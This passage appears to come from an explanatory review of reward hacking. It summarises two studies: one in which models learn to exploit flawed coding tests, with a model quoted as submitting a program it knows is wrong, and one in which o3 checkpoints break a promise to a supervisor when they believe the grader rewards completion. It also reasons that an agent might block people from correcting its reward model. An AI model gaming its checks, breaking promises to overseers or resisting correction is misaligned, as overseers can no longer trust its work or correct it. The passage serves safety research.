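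This process corrects an error only after the agent has acted on it. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to try a bad strategy before training can reinforce it, which gives people a chance to notice. An agent that can predict the results of its actions may work out the strategy in advance and first carry it out when the consequences are already serious. It might also predict that people will correct the reward model afterwards. If the correction would prevent outcomes that the current reward model rates highly, a plan that stops people from making the correction will score higher.

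In an extreme case, an agent with access to the reward model's weights could calculate which situations would score highest. Researchers have similarly adjusted images until a classifier rated them as extremely dog-like, and the results were not pictures of dogs. The situations a reward model rates highest might be equally far from anything people want.

Developers could penalise unfamiliar outcomes, but this needs a detector that the agent can't fool, and it discourages good outcomes that are new. Ensembles and KL penalties have the same limits here as with other learned scorers.

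This argument applies only partly to a planner trained on a frozen executor's success. During training, the executor tries every plan before the plan earns a reward, and developers can run those trials where a bad plan does little damage. Once the planner is in use, however, it may write a plan that no executor has tried, and the first trial is then on a real task.

### Learning what the tests accept

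In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked what a model learns about a flawed success check before it begins to exploit it. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on competition programming problems. The model wrote the programs itself, without a separate planner. Its reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set that left three ways to cheat. One was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They measured true success with a complete set of tests that was not used in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and less than 10% on the complete one.

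At each stage of training, the model received the same collection of problems and submitted programs. For each program, it was asked whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass while failing the task. Two judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of hacks in the collection for which all three answers scored at least 4.

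| Milestone | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model starts to assess whether programs are correct | 27 |
| Model starts to predict what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Model starts to explain how exploits work | 103 |
| Combined score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Hacks stay at or above 25% of the model's own programs | 164 |

True success peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%.

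The combined score also helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with a hack rate below 5%, those with a low combined score averaged a 5% hack rate twenty steps later, while those with a high score averaged 37%. This comparison holds the current hack rate roughly constant but not the training step. Checkpoints with high scores probably come later in training, which could account for some of the difference.

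Larger models of the same family learned more about the tests and cheated more:

| Model size | Combined score after training | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.78 | 65% |

The pattern suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to recognise and use such exploits. Ability alone doesn't determine how often a model uses them. In a comparison of model families and sizes, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest combined score, at 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48%.

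Good answers to these questions don't show that a model aims at the tests when it writes its own programs, because the questions mention a limited evaluator and ask for a way past it. The judges also scored how clear and specific each answer was without seeing any test results, so a confident but wrong prediction could get a high mark.

Beigi and colleagues changed the reward partway through training and showed that a model can retain information about exploits while rarely using them. At about step 180, they switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they switched this copy back to the flawed tests after 80 steps, its hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

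They also trained copies with two of the three exploits blocked. After 60 steps, the remaining exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks. Selection explains this as well as a deliberate search for the unblocked exploit does. Training had stopped rewarding two exploits and still rewarded the third, and nobody had told the model about the change.

Evidence from the model's internal activity bears more directly on motive. Beigi and colleagues found patterns in this activity that correlated with high scores on the three questions. Suppressing them lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The patterns therefore contribute to hacking, but suppressing them also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests and honestly solved part of the task.

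In one example from step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that its program did not sort the list as required, then continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." Taken at face value, this reasoning shows that the model submitted the program because it predicted the tests would accept it. The share of reasoning that described hacks as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share that described them as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. But written reasoning can be a poor guide to what caused a choice, so it can't establish how often the model aimed at the score.

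### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used list comprehensions:

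gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. A model that writes list comprehensions out of habit has a gap of about zero. The documents give the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. Højmark and colleagues put these preferences in training documents because a capable model that reads them in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

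They first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

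The effect was largest in a task where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but can complete its work only by breaking that promise. The documents for this task described either the grader or OpenAI's leadership as rewarding honesty, and the other as rewarding task completion.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
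|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Most of the gap therefore came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. That copy kept its promise in 91% of cases, even though its documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring completion.

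Højmark and colleagues call this sensitivity to the grader "reward-seeking" and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model might have a habit of skipping difficult tests, for example, without a general tendency to do what a grader rewards. Training a model to hack can increase both. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The results hold only for the kinds of task tested, and they don't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

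These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model aim at the score, but a planner trained on one executor's success may have less to gain from doing so. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because it works across many training environments with different graders. With one executor and one success check, a fixed habit can earn as much reward as predicting what the check will accept. Predicting is more useful to a planner trained on many kinds of task, each with its own check. A planner may also inherit reward-seeking from its starting model, which has often been through reinforcement learning already.

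None of these experiments used a planner with a frozen executor, but a developer could adapt the last one. The documents for one copy of the planner would describe users who favour thorough error handling and a success check that favours short programs, and the documents for the other copy would swap these preferences. If the two copies' plans differed more after training on the executor's success than before, the training would have made the planner more inclined to aim at the score.
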